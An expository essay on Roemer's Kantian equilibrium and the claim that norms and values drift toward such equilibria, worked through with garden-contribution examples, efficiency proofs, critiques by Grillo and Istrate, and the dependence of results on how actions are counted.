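# Kantian equilibria as points toward which norms and values tend

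## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A Kantian equilibrium is a pattern of conduct that no participant would want everyone to change in the same way. The economist John Roemer brought the term into game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In *Kantian Equilibrium*, Roemer (2010) considered games in which people make contributions. The contributions form a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like all of them to rise or fall by the same factor. The name refers to Immanuel Kant, who tested a rule of action by imagining it as a law for everybody.

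That definition describes an equilibrium without implying that anyone reaches it. A much stronger claim is that norms and values tend toward Kantian equilibria when people reflect and when they interact, and that this tendency distinguishes genuine values from things people hold or profess for other reasons. No single published work seems to state and defend the whole claim. Its parts come from Roemer's economics, the evolutionary models of the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, constructivist ethics (roughly, the view that moral truths depend on what agents would settle on by reasoning well), and recent research on representing human values for AI systems.

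### One game with two answers

Suppose Anna and Ben share a garden. Anna does an amount of work x1 and Ben does x2, and each can choose any amount from zero up. Both enjoy the whole result, x1 + x2, but each bears the burden of only their own work, which is the square of the amount they do. Anna therefore ends up with x1 + x2 − x1², and Ben with x1 + x2 − x2². These numbers are their payoffs, which measure how good the result is for each person in their own judgment. A game, in the technical sense, consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs from every combination of actions.

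Anna might reason that she can't control Ben's work, so she can ignore x2 and choose the x1 that maximizes x1 − x1², which is 0.5. Ben reasons the same way and also contributes 0.5, so each gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no one gains by changing only their own action. It is an unusually firm one, because 0.5 is Anna's best choice whatever Ben does.

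Or she might ask which amount x she would like both of them to contribute. If both contribute x, her payoff is 2x − x², which reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1. Ben would choose the same amount, so both contributing 1 is a simple Kantian equilibrium, the kind in which everyone takes the same action.

| Anna contributes | Ben contributes | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
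| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The Nash outcome is not Pareto efficient, because both neighbours prefer the outcome where each contributes 1. The Kantian outcome is Pareto efficient because its two payoffs add up to 2 and no other pair of contributions gives as large a total, so Anna could gain only if Ben lost.

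The last row of the table shows that if Ben contributes 1, Anna can raise her payoff to 1.25 by cutting her own contribution to 0.5. Anyone who thinks that people move toward the Kantian outcome therefore has to explain why they stay there.

Roemer's lecture slides *How we cooperate* (2018) contrast two ways of thinking. The Nash player takes what others are doing as given and looks for the best reply, while the Kantian player asks, "What is the single strategy I would most like all of us to play?" Roemer's book *How We Cooperate* (2019) calls the second way of thinking Kantian optimization.

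### Kant's question and Roemer's

Under Kant's formula of universal law, a person should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, including their purpose, such as "I will make a promise I don't intend to keep whenever I need money". *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) links Roemer's agents to this formula and distinguishes them from Douglas Hofstadter's "superrational" agents. A superrational Anna contributes 1 because she thinks that if reasoning leads her to an answer, it must lead Ben to the same one. Roemer's Anna picks the action she would like them both to take, without considering what Ben might do on his own.

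Kantian equilibrium is further from Kant than its name suggests. Kant asks whether a person could will a maxim as a law for everyone without their will conflicting with itself, and what the person happens to enjoy isn't supposed to settle that. Roemer's agents consult only their own preferences. Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, says explicitly that a player who asks which strategy he'd like both players to use is thinking about his own welfare, not the other player's. He compares this to two people building a house. I may help you build it because I need shelter and can't manage alone, even if I don't care that it will shelter you too.

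So the answer depends on people's tastes. If garden work tired Ben twice as much, so that his cost was 2·x2², he would want both of them to contribute 0.5, while Anna would still want 1. No single amount would then suit them both, which is why Roemer also has a "multiplicative" version, in which each person considers rescaling everybody's contribution by the same factor. The answer also depends on who counts as a participant, so a Kantian equilibrium need not be what Kant had in mind. If only two firms count, their equilibrium is a cartel in which each holds back output to keep prices high, as it would like both to do, and their customers have no say.

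Roemer thinks it makes sense to ask the Kantian question, what one would like everyone to do, only where people have reason to trust that others will ask it too. That trust has to come from past dealings or a common culture. If Ben turns out to be a Nash player, Anna's contribution of 1 leaves her with only 0.5. In a true one-off encounter between strangers, Roemer regards Nash play as the rational choice.

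### Norms, values and what is supposed to fall away

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Roemer uses "social norm" more narrowly, following the social theorist Jon Elster, to mean a rule that people enforce by punishing both those who break it and those who fail to punish. Recycling in a town where nobody checks the bins can be a norm in the wider sense but not in Elster's. Roemer takes such unobserved recycling as a sign that people sometimes cooperate without the threat of punishment.

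A value is a consideration that a person treats as worth honouring in choice, and not only as a means to something else. The claim contrasts values with three sorts of consideration that can pass for them:

- Instrumental considerations are ones a person holds as a means. Acquiring wealth is the usual example.
- Strategic considerations are ones a person professes or follows to get an advantage over others, as when a trader praises fair dealing because the praise brings in customers.
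- Ideological considerations are ones a person holds as a mark of belonging to a group, or because they serve some arrangement of power.

These labels describe how somebody holds a consideration, which often isn't clear from their words alone. "Family Values" can signal political allegiance or be shorthand for a thought-out position on the welfare of children.

Conduct doesn't reveal it either. Anna may contribute 1 because that is what she'd like both of them to do, or because she is afraid of what Ben will tell the street. She may also be maximizing the sum of their payoffs out of pure benevolence, which in this game leads her to contribute 1 as well. Roemer conjectures that few people reason in this last way, but leaves that for experiments to check. He also concedes that when people play the simple Kantian equilibrium, it is difficult to establish whether they got there by asking the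 Kantian question or by fearing punishment. This makes it hard to sort genuine values from strategic ones by watching what people do.

### What an attractor is

The word "drift" needs a more exact meaning, and the theory of dynamical systems has one. Begin with a state, meaning a full description of how things stand at a moment, and an updating process, meaning a rule that takes each state to the next. A fixed point is a state that the process leaves alone. An attractor is a state to which the process returns after small disturbances, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. (Mathematicians also allow attractors that are cycles or stranger sets, but single states are enough for the present claim.)

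In the garden, the state is the pair of contributions. If Anna and Ben each switch every season to whatever would have given the highest payoff against the other's last contribution, they end up at 0.5 each, wherever they start. The Nash equilibrium is then the attractor, its basin includes every starting point, and the Kantian equilibrium isn't even a fixed point. But if they start out equal, meet once a season, try a small change that applies to both, and keep it if both like the result, their contributions gradually rise to 1 and stay there. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether a Kantian equilibrium attracts anything depends on how people revise their conduct.

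Roemer's 2017 draft contains a less artificial case. People in a town will recycle if they see that a large enough fraction of the town already does, and that fraction varies from person to person. The state is the share of people now recycling, and next month's share is the proportion of people whose requirement this month's share has met. In the case Roemer draws, one fixed point, somewhere in the middle, is stable, and the two where nobody or everybody recycles are unstable.

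Suppose the stable share is 60%. If 50% of people recycle this month, more than 50% have their requirement met, so the share rises. If 70% recycle, fewer than 70% have their requirement met, so it falls. If everyone recycles, all requirements are met and nothing changes until a few people lapse. Then the most demanding of the rest stop, which leads the next most demanding to stop, and the share falls back to 60%.

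This is a difficulty for the claim, and it comes from Roemer, the theory's founder. It shows that a Kantian equilibrium is not necessarily an attractor. Each resident would like everybody to recycle, but in Roemer's model universal recycling is a fixed point that a slight disturbance destroys, and the attractor is a mixture of recyclers and non-recyclers. The result depends on the assumed spread of requirements. If nobody needed to see more than 90% of the town recycling, universal recycling would survive a small lapse.

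Reflection can also be an updating process, with a person's values and principles as the state. Meaning Labs' *Human Moral Learning*, a set of notes on several philosophers of agency, describes one such process. People live by a working set of values until they find in a hard situation that the set is inadequate. They then go through a period of moral learning, often prompted by emotions, and come out with a replacement that they recognize as an improvement. The notes present this as an idealized model, not a description of actual behaviour. Even if it were accurate, two people who start with different sets might not finish with the same one. A commenter on the forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms* flatly denies that all human values fall into a single attractor upon reflection. The commenter gives no argument, but whether they do is the right question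 to argue about.

### Where the claim comes from, and its four parts

Much of the recent interest comes from work on AI and institutions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argued that making each AI system do what its operator wants isn't enough, because the companies and markets that deploy these systems can have bad aims. Systems and institutions both need some representation of what people value, and records of people's choices are a poor one, since they mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure.

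Two passages in that paper come close to the claim. The first objects to treating people as individual optimizers and points out that many people universalize, asking what would happen if their peers reasoned as they do. It cites Roemer's 2010 article. The second reports the philosopher J. David Velleman's idea that values are considerations that stay beneficial across many standpoints, as honesty tends to, while instrumental and merely local concerns do not.

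Something can survive the change of standpoints without being what everyone would want everyone to do. The paper doesn't equate the two, and doing so would take an argument. "Contribute 0.5" is good advice for both Anna and Ben, whatever the other does, so in one sense it is beneficial from every standpoint in the garden, but both would still like to abandon it together.

No statement of the attractor claim has been found in the paper or its public drafts. The abstract of *Full-Stack Alignment*, an earlier workshop version by Lowe, Edelman and colleagues, promises to "distinguish genuine values from fleeting preferences" but does not mention equilibria. A working draft from the Full Stack Alignment Task Force criticizes utility theory for not explaining how people reshape their preferences. A research plan from the same task force warns of "value collapse", in which money or status crowds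 out the richer set of things a person used to care about. The Meaning Alignment Institute's public announcement, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, contrasts honesty with an addiction or a political slogan. All of these express the hope of telling real values from false ones, and the attractor claim adds a mechanism, a drift toward Kantian equilibria.

With the mechanism included, the claim has four parts:

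1. The target is well defined. For a given situation there is a fact about which patterns of conduct are Kantian equilibria.
2. Reflection leads to it. People who think over their principles end up closer to such patterns than they began.
3. Interaction leads to it. Groups whose members bargain with, imitate and sanction one another also move that way.
4. What drops out along the way was not a genuine value.

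Any of these could hold while the others fail. The garden has a clear target, but the best replies each season still lead away from it. Roemer comes closest to a claim about interaction in the abstract of a talk, *Kantian equilibrium externalities and social ethos*. It suggests that if cultures evolve by group selection, with more successful groups displacing less successful ones, then the efficiency of Kantian conduct supports the hypothesis that it is more common than economists suppose. This suggestion depends mostly on the assumption of group selection, and conduct can be common without being what norms and values tend toward.

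The part about genuine values is the boldest, since it requires the process to discard only what isn't a genuine value. Someone may care deeply about a life of monastic prayer without wanting everyone to take it up. If the test applies to "enter a monastery", it rejects something that looks very much like a value. The monk would pass if the test applied to "follow your vocation" instead, but then perhaps nearly everyone would.

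## Definitions and theorems: what a Kantian equilibrium is and guarantees

Before norms or values can drift toward a Kantian equilibrium, there has to be one for them to drift toward. When each player's action is a number, such as an amount of work or money, this is a question for mathematics. Let E1, E2, …, En be the actions of n players, and let Vi be the payoff of player i, which depends on all of them. Roemer uses three definitions, which differ in the common change that a player imagines:

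- A simple Kantian equilibrium is a single action E* that everyone takes, such that Vi(E, E, …, E) is highest at E = E* for every player i.
- A multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is a list of actions such that Vi(rE1, rE2, …, rEn) is highest at r = 1 for every player i, where r can be any number from zero up. Nobody would like to rescale everyone's action.
- An additive Kantian equilibrium is a list of actions such that Vi(E1 + r, E2 + r, …, En + r) is highest at r = 0 for every player i, where r can be negative as long as no action drops below zero. Nobody would like to add the same amount to everyone's action, or to take it away.

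Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, gives everyday examples of rescaling and adding. For rescaling, a fisher who feels like fishing 5% longer asks herself how she would like it if everyone on the lake fished 5% longer. For adding, a hunter who feels like taking a two-hour nap asks himself how he would like it if the whole party took one.

In Anna and Ben's garden, all three definitions give the same equilibrium, in which both contribute 1. From there, multiplying both contributions by r gives each of them 2r − r², which is highest at r = 1, and adding r to both contributions gives each 2(1 + r) − (1 + r)², which is highest at r = 0. Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, notes that the three definitions coincide in symmetric games generally, meaning games in which the players could swap places without changing the game. When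 the players differ, the definitions can give different equilibria.

Players who reason in the Kantian way will stay at a Kantian equilibrium if they are already there, but Roemer admits he has no obvious account of how they would converge on it. He adds, fairly, that Nash's theory has the same gap.

### The efficiency theorem

A game is strictly monotone if larger actions by other people always help you, or if they always hurt you. The garden is an example of the first kind, and fishing on a crowded lake is an example of the second, since every extra hour that somebody else fishes leaves less for you. Roemer proves that any simple Kantian equilibrium of a strictly monotone game is Pareto efficient, whether or not the players are alike.

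To prove this, suppose a group of gardeners is at a simple Kantian equilibrium E*, and someone proposes a different list of contributions that would make at least one of them better off and nobody worse off. Let Cara be the gardener who would contribute most under the proposal, and amend it so that everyone else contributes as much as she does. Her own work hasn't changed and the others are doing more, so she prefers the amended proposal to the original, which she already liked at least as much as E*. Cara therefore prefers the amended proposal to E*. But everyone contributes the same amount under the amended proposal, and by the definition of a simple Kantian equilibrium, no gardener prefers a different common contribution to E*. So no such proposal exists.

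If everyone already contributes the same amount under the proposal, nobody needs to be brought up to Cara's level. Whoever gains from the proposal then prefers that common amount to E*, which is the same contradiction. For the lake, we instead take the person who would fish least and bring everyone else down to that amount.

It also carries over to multiplicative equilibria, with ratios in place of amounts. Cara is the gardener whose contribution the proposal would multiply by the largest factor. If everybody multiplied their contribution by her factor, she would contribute exactly as much as under the proposal, and nobody else would contribute less. She would therefore prefer this rescaling to the equilibrium, which is again impossible, because in a multiplicative equilibrium nobody prefers any rescaling.

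Working out the factor means dividing by what people contribute now, so the contributions have to be above zero. If Anna and Ben both contribute nothing, every multiple of their contributions is also zero, so neither can prefer a different multiple. Contributing nothing is therefore a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, although both would much prefer that each contributed 1. Similarly, if nobody in a town recycles, considering what would happen if everyone recycled 10% more gives nobody a reason to start. Contributing nothing is not an additive Kantian equilibrium, because Anna and Ben would both like to add 1 to everybody's contribution.

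Efficiency also doesn't always mean full cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0 and mutual defection gives each −0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. If the players may randomize, and both cooperate with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 0.5p(1 − p) − 0.2(1 − p)². This is highest when p is about 0.64, where each expects about 0.09, compared with 0 under full cooperation.

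Each player would most like both to follow the rule of cheating about a third of the time, because a lone defector gains more than a lone cooperator loses and each player is equally likely to be either. Roemer shows that full cooperation falls short in every such game where the gain exceeds the loss. His first article on Kantian play, Roemer (2010), already described its result as "considerable but not unqualified cooperation". Kantian norms can therefore differ from ordinary moral rules such as "never cheat".

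### An unequal garden

Now let Ben be much stronger, so that work is easier for him. Anna still gets x1 + x2 − x1², but Ben now gets x1 + x2 − x2²/9. There is no longer a simple Kantian equilibrium, because Anna would like both of them to contribute 1 and Ben would like both to contribute 9.

The game has a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Rescaling both contributions by r gives Anna r(x1 + x2) − r²x1². This can be highest at r = 1 only if its slope there is zero, so x1 + x2 = 2x1². The same step for Ben gives x1 + x2 = 2x2²/9. Equating the right-hand sides gives x2 = 3x1, and substituting that into Anna's equation gives 4x1 = 2x1². Apart from the all-zero solution, this means x1 = 2 and x2 = 6. The total is 8, and each player bears a cost of 4 and ends up with 4.

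If they think in the Nash way instead, Anna maximizes x1 − x1² and contributes 0.5, while Ben maximizes x2 − x2²/9 and contributes 4.5. The total is 5. Anna gets 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 and Ben gets 5 − 2.25 = 2.75.

Anna is worse off in the Kantian outcome than under Nash play. She enjoys 3 more units of garden, but her costs rise by 3.75 because she does four times as much work, while Ben does only a third more. The outcome is still efficient, since no other pair of contributions would make her better off without making Ben worse off. She would prefer to go back to 0.5 and 4.5, but 2 and 6 is a Kantian equilibrium because no common rescaling of those contributions gets her there.

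Efficiency here assumes that Anna and Ben can't pay each other. If they contributed 1 and 9, their payoffs would be 9 and 1, and Anna could give Ben 4 to leave them with 5 each, which is more than 4 each. Roemer distinguishes outcomes that are efficient in the game from those that are efficient in the whole economy. He proves efficiency in the whole economy for a lake where every fisher keeps their own catch, but that result depends on the rule for sharing what people produce.

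The pair (1, 9) is also the additive equilibrium. Adding r to both contributions changes the total by 2r, so Anna is content when 2 = 2x1 and Ben when 2 = 2x2/9. In this case Ben loses, getting 1 instead of the 2.75 he gets from Nash play. Anna and Ben would also choose this pair if they set a rule for both roles before a coin toss decided who would be the strong one, since each would then want to maximize the average of the two payoffs.

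Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, objects to Roemer's theory on this ground. He holds that cooperation essentially benefits everyone involved, so a theory of it shouldn't leave anyone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his example, two people with incomes of 1 and 3 pay into a common fund, and each person's payoff is the fund multiplied by the income they keep. In the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person pays nothing and the richer one pays 1.5, which gives them payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. In the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, both pay half their income, and the payoffs are 1 and 3. The poorer person could rightly object that her payoff is a third lower than in the Nash equilibrium, even though giving equal shares of income sounds fair.

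To fix this, he counts two people's actions as alike if together they give both people the same gain over the Nash outcome. Anna then asks what she would contribute if Ben always contributed whatever kept their gains equal. Both want the largest equal gain, so they agree on the contributions. In the income example, the contributions are 0.1875 and 1.8125, and each person gains 0.125. In the unequal garden, equal gains require x2²/9 = x1² + 2, and the best such pair is about 1.63 and 6.48, which gives each person a gain of about 0.70.

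| How they choose | Anna contributes | Ben contributes | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Multiplicative Kantian | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Additive Kantian | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Equal gain | 1.63 | 6.48 | 5.45 | 3.45 |

Grillo proves that nobody can lose by his method and that its outcome is efficient under mild conditions on the available payoffs. However, the method requires comparing a unit of Anna's satisfaction with a unit of Ben's, which Roemer's rescaling does not. Grillo also offers a version in which people agree on a target and count actions as alike when they bring everyone the same fraction of the way there. This version avoids comparisons between people, but it works for any efficient target that everyone prefers to Nash play, so universalizing does very little to determine the outcome. Grillo grants that agreeing on the target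 already takes some coordination. Roemer's own definition is just as permissive if one may change how actions are measured. Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* that a suitable shift of coordinates can turn any interior efficient outcome into a multiplicative equilibrium.

One could say that Anna has no real grievance, because she was never entitled to the 4.75 she got by letting a stronger neighbour do nine-tenths of the work. Grillo accepts that his equal division will appeal to people only as far as they regard the uncooperative outcome as a fair starting point. But whether her loss is fair doesn't matter much for the claim about drift. Anna does better when nobody universalizes, and if she foresees her loss, she has a motive to keep the practice from spreading.

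### Finding the equilibrium and agreeing on it

In the games discussed so far, people choose amounts. The theory works less well in finite games, where people pick from a list of options. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, by Gabriel Istrate, mostly catalogues the difficulties.

It is not always best for everyone to take the same action. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people may each send in their name for a prize, and someone wins only if theirs is the only name sent. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. The best common rule is for each person to send their name with probability 1/20, which gives each about a 1.9% chance of winning and leaves the prize unclaimed about 62% of the time. Drawing lots beforehand would give everyone a 5% chance and ensure that someone wins, but it requires communication.

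Similar trouble arises when two people want to spend the evening together, but she prefers dancing and he prefers boxing. In a version Roemer works through, a shared evening is worth 1 to the person whose favourite it is and 0.75 to the other. If each goes alone to their own favourite, they get 0.01 each, and if each goes alone to the other's favourite, they get nothing. Suppose both must pick their own favourite with the same probability. The best probability is a little over one half, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.44. Always going to the boxing would give her 0.75 and him 1, so the simple Kantian equilibrium isn't efficient. The theorem doesn't apply because the game isn't monotone, since whether his choosing boxing helps her depends on where she goes. For a similar game, Istrate suggests that both follow the result of a single coin toss, which in Roemer's version would give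 each an expected payoff of 0.875.

A Kantian equilibrium can be hard to compute. Istrate considers two players in symmetric positions and asks whether some randomized strategy, if both used it, would give each of them at least a certain payoff. He proves that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all such games as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. Small games are easy to solve, and so are symmetric games in which people gain only by matching one another. But the result counts against any general assumption that people who think long enough about what everyone should do will find the answer.

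When a game has several Kantian equilibria, players may choose actions from different ones. In one of Istrate's games, (C, C) and (E, E) are both Kantian equilibria and give each player 5, but if one player picks C and the other E, they get 1 and 2, even though each has acted on a principle they could recommend to everyone. Istrate calculates that when k players choose at random among m equally good Kantian actions, the best common payoff can be up to m^(k−1) times their expected payoff, which is 16 times for three players and four actions.

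Many norms are like this, such as which side of the road to drive on. In these cases people need a convention, and asking the Kantian question doesn't give them one. Istrate concludes that there might be no general definition of Kantian equilibrium that is useful in practice.

### Whether Kantian reasoning is rational

In the equal garden, Anna gains 0.25 by contributing 0.5 instead of 1, whatever Ben does, and her choice doesn't cause his. Why should she care what would happen if he did the same, when he is free to do something else?

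Istrate reports that Elster regards Kantian optimization as a kind of magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence things outside their control. Another critic calls it "voodoo causation". The game theorist Ken Binmore has long made a similar complaint about reasoning from symmetry, which he calls the fallacy of the twins. Two people who think exactly alike will choose alike, but that doesn't mean either can choose for both.

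Hofstadter's superrational players could answer that Anna's choice needn't cause Ben's if it is good evidence about what he will do. In the garden example, suppose Ben will contribute either 1 or 0.5. Contributing 1 then gives Anna the higher expected payoff only if the probability that Ben contributes 1 is more than 50 percentage points higher given that she does than given that she doesn't. Identical twins might choose that similarly, but it is a lot to expect of neighbours. Elster and Binmore could also reply that Anna's choice would only tell her about Ben's, not change it, and decision theorists still disagree about whether evidence of this sort is a reason to act.

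Roemer replies, without relying on evidence of this kind, that Kantian reasoning suits situations of solidarity as well as trust. By solidarity he means that people's circumstances give them the same interests, not that they feel warmly toward one another. He grants that Anna would do better still if Ben cooperated and she cheated. But if cooperation makes everyone better off, and if people have evolved to think in a way that achieves it, he wonders what use there is in calling that way of thinking irrational.

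This answers part of the objection, because trust removes Anna's fear of doing her share alone. But the temptation not to contribute is still 0.25, whether she trusts Ben or not. If she wants the highest payoff for herself, being sure of Ben's contribution gives her no reason to match it. In 2015 Roemer wrote that playing the Kantian strategy is "motivated entirely by self-interest", but in the later article he writes that many people do it because they think it the right thing to do. The two descriptions are compatible if Anna considers only common actions for moral reasons and then ranks those actions by self-interest. But then her moral reasons explain why she resists the temptation, which is what the critics asked about. On this reading, Anna isn't deluded about causes, but she isn't maximizing her own payoff either.

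The critics think people cooperate because they fear punishment. Roemer thinks this explanation is weaker than his own. Punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off. Suppose everyone knows that the game has three rounds. Nobody will punish cheats in the third, because there is no fourth round in which they could be punished for failing to. Knowing this, people cheat in the second round, and by the same reasoning they cheat in the first. Selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation through punishment only if the game has no known end. Real communities do punish cheats, and Roemer suspects that the punishers are themselves asking what they would like every punisher to do.

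Roemer's reply still requires someone to cooperate first, because if everyone in a town waits to see others cooperate, the town can remain without any cooperators. He calls people who cooperate without waiting "saints", and thinks that practically every successful case has involved a few of them. He can't appeal to trust in the case of saints, so the critics' question remains unanswered for them.

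In team reasoning, a theory associated with the economist Michael Bacharach, each player asks "What should we do?", works out the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does her part in it. The combination needn't be symmetrical. A couple who reason as a team can both go to the boxing, and if the gardeners aim as a team to maximize the sum of their payoffs, the stronger one will contribute 9 and the weaker one 1. A Kantian player, by contrast, considers only common changes and ranks them by her own preferences. Istrate finds that, under his formal definitions of both ideas, every Kantian equilibrium is a team-reasoning equilibrium, but not the reverse.

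Team reasoning faces much the same objection, since one can still ask why Anna should think as a member of the team. Both theories look best where there is no temptation to resist. Suppose two people win a large prize if both say "high", a small one if both say "low", and nothing if they differ. Each should say whatever the other will say, so Nash reasoning doesn't determine which word to choose. Each can settle on "high" by asking what they would like both to say, without believing that their choice influences the other's.

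### From actions to values

No one seems to have defined a Kantian equilibrium for values, so we have to construct a definition. Norms are easier because a norm such as "Everyone clears the snow outside their own house" is a pattern of action, which residents can judge by the preferences they already have. If a norm sets how much each person does, and each person is always better off when others do more, the efficiency theorem applies directly.

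The natural way to define a Kantian equilibrium for values is to start from Istrate's general definition, which doesn't require actions to be numbers. It needs a set of options and a rule for changing everyone's option together. Here the options are value sets, meaning collections of things to honour when choosing, and the rule is "everyone adopts this one instead". A value set is in Kantian equilibrium if the people who hold it would not want everyone to switch to another.

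The efficiency theorem doesn't carry over to norms and values. The argument about Cara required contributions that could be ordered from least to most, and more from others always had to be better. Loyalty and candour can't be put in a single order like this, and nobody can raise the rest of the village to Cara's level of them in the sense the argument requires.

A worse problem is that changing people's values also changes how they judge those values. In the garden, Anna's payoffs are fixed before she asks what everyone should do. But her values are a large part of why she prefers one world to another. If one village prizes silence and another prizes festivals, the silent villagers might give a 9 to a world where everyone prizes silence and a 2 to one where everyone prizes festivals. The festive villagers might give these worlds a 3 and an 8. Neither village would want everyone to switch,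 so both sets of values pass.

Most values that concern how the world goes, not just silence and festivals, will do well by their own measure when everyone holds them, because people who hold a value tend to bring about what it favours. This includes a code of honour that requires men to avenge every insult, provided its holders find a world without vengeance contemptible enough. It also includes a creed whose followers want above all for everyone to follow it.

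Some value sets fail because they are self-defeating when everyone holds them. If Anna and Ben care only about their own payoffs and pursue them directly, they get 0.75 each in the equal garden. They would get 1 each if both cared about doing the share they would like from everyone. A different value set therefore does better by the selfish one's own measure, and people with selfish values should want everyone, including themselves, to give them up. A taste that is satisfying only while few people share it fails in the same way. Ruling out such values is a real restriction, but many very different ways of life satisfy it.

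One could make the test stricter by judging all value sets on a single outside measure, such as health or income. Silence and festivals could then both pass only if they tied. But the choice of measure would determine the result, and passing would show only that a value is a good means to health or income.

Ties also increase the number of equilibria. Suppose a group has ten independent matters to settle, each with two equally good options, such as which side of the road to drive on. That makes 1,024 combinations, and nobody would want everyone to switch from one to another. Narrowing the alternatives people consider adds still more equilibria. If people compare their values only with slight variations on them, a set of values can be an equilibrium even though a very different set would be much better, much as idleness was an equilibrium when the gardeners could only rescale their effort.

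So many value sets pass the constructed definition because it counts only the wishes of people who already hold the value set. If the silent and the festive villagers lived in one town and everyone had a veto, neither value set would pass, for the same reason that no single contribution suited both Anna and a much stronger Ben.

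## How the answer depends on what counts as the same action

To find a Kantian equilibrium, players imagine everyone making the same change. But what "10% more from both of us" means depends on whether Anna and Ben count all their hours in the garden or only the hours beyond some minimum. The facts about the garden, including what each of them can do and how much they enjoy the result, don't settle which way they should count.

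Relabelling actions doesn't affect Nash equilibrium. When Anna looks for her best reply, she holds Ben's work fixed and compares her own options. Whether she calls an afternoon's digging "three hours" or "two hours more than usual", she has the same options, and the same one is best. If Anna is a Kantian player, she compares combinations in which Ben's action changes along with hers, and relabelling the actions can change which combinations she compares.

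This can happen even when actions aren't amounts. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia 2025) gives an example in which two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise both get nothing. A player who asks what she would like both of them to choose will pick left, because matching on middle or right pays nothing. Swapping the words "middle" and "right" for one of the players makes every matching pair pay 1, so all three choices become equally good by the Kantian test. The swap doesn't change anyone's options or payoffs, and the three combinations that pay are Nash equilibria both before and after it.

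If norms tend toward Kantian equilibria, and those equilibria depend on how people describe their actions, then predicting where a norm is heading requires knowing which description people use.

### Where to start counting

In the garden where Anna and Ben are equally strong, each gets x1 + x2 minus the square of their own contribution. If Anna is a multiplicative Kantian and Ben is a Nasher, Roemer's word for someone who reasons in the Nash way, Ben contributes 0.5 whatever Anna does. Anna looks for an amount at which she wouldn't want to rescale both contributions. Rescaling by r gives her r(x1 + 0.5) − r²x1². The slope of this must be zero at r = 1 for it to be highest there, so x1 + 0.5 = 2x1². The positive solution is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Anna ends up with about 0.65 and Ben with about 1.06.

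Now suppose Anna counts only work beyond 0.5, the amount each of them would do out of self-interest anyway. Ben's excess is zero, so rescaling doesn't change it. If Anna's excess is z, rescaling by r gives her a payoff of (0.5 + rz) + 0.5 − (0.5 + rz)², whose slope at r = 1 is −2z². This is negative whenever z is above zero, so she would prefer to scale down. She therefore contributes 0.5, and both of them get 0.75.

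If Ben is also a Kantian who counts from 0.5, and both have an excess of z, the slope becomes z − 2z². This is zero at z = 0.5, where both contribute 1 and get 1 each, as they would if they counted from zero. Counting from 0.5 therefore seems to protect Anna from a Nasher without reducing what she gets when she meets another Kantian.

But the slope is also zero at z = 0. Two Kantians who each contribute 0.5 have no excess to rescale, so they can stay there indefinitely. When they counted from zero, they could get stuck this way only by contributing nothing. Counting from 0.5 turns the Nash outcome into a Kantian equilibrium, and Anna and Ben reach 1 each only if they pick the better of two equilibria. Someone who believes that people drift toward Kantian equilibria could also claim to be right even if people never moved from the Nash outcome.

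The starting point could also come from history. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) has players judge common changes against what they did in the previous round, and concludes that Kantian equilibrium depends on both that status quo and the rule for changing actions. Two towns with identical populations and payoffs could have different Kantian equilibria because they started from different actions.

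### One test, any efficient outcome

Baselines matter more when people differ. In the garden where Ben is much stronger, Anna gets x1 + x2 − x1² and Ben gets x1 + x2 − x2²/9. Roemer's multiplicative test, Grillo's equal-gain rule and Roemer's additive test gave three different answers there. The multiplicative test alone can give all three, depending on how much of Ben's work we treat as a minimum he owes anyway, if we count only the work he does beyond that minimum.

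| Ben's uncounted minimum | Anna contributes | Ben contributes | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.78 | 1.63 | 6.48 | 5.45 | 3.45 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

In the last row, a man of Ben's strength is expected to do 8 as a matter of course, so he and Anna each count as contributing 1.

These are cases of the result that Sloev and Lianos prove in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, where the shift of coordinates amounts to a minimum for each person. Their result covers every efficient outcome in which everyone contributes something, provided that extra work brings diminishing net benefits and that more work from other people always helps or always hurts.

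For two players, the proof can be drawn on a graph with Anna's contribution on one axis and Ben's on the other. One curve runs through all the combinations that Anna likes exactly as much as the outcome in question, and a second curve does the same for Ben. At an efficient outcome, the two curves share a tangent line, and a very small move along that line makes no difference to either player. Rescaling moves the outcome along the straight line that joins it to the point from which the players count their contributions. If that point lies on the shared tangent, neither player wants to rescale. The tangent always contains a suitable point at which both players contribute less than they do at the outcome, and the coordinates of that point are the minimums.

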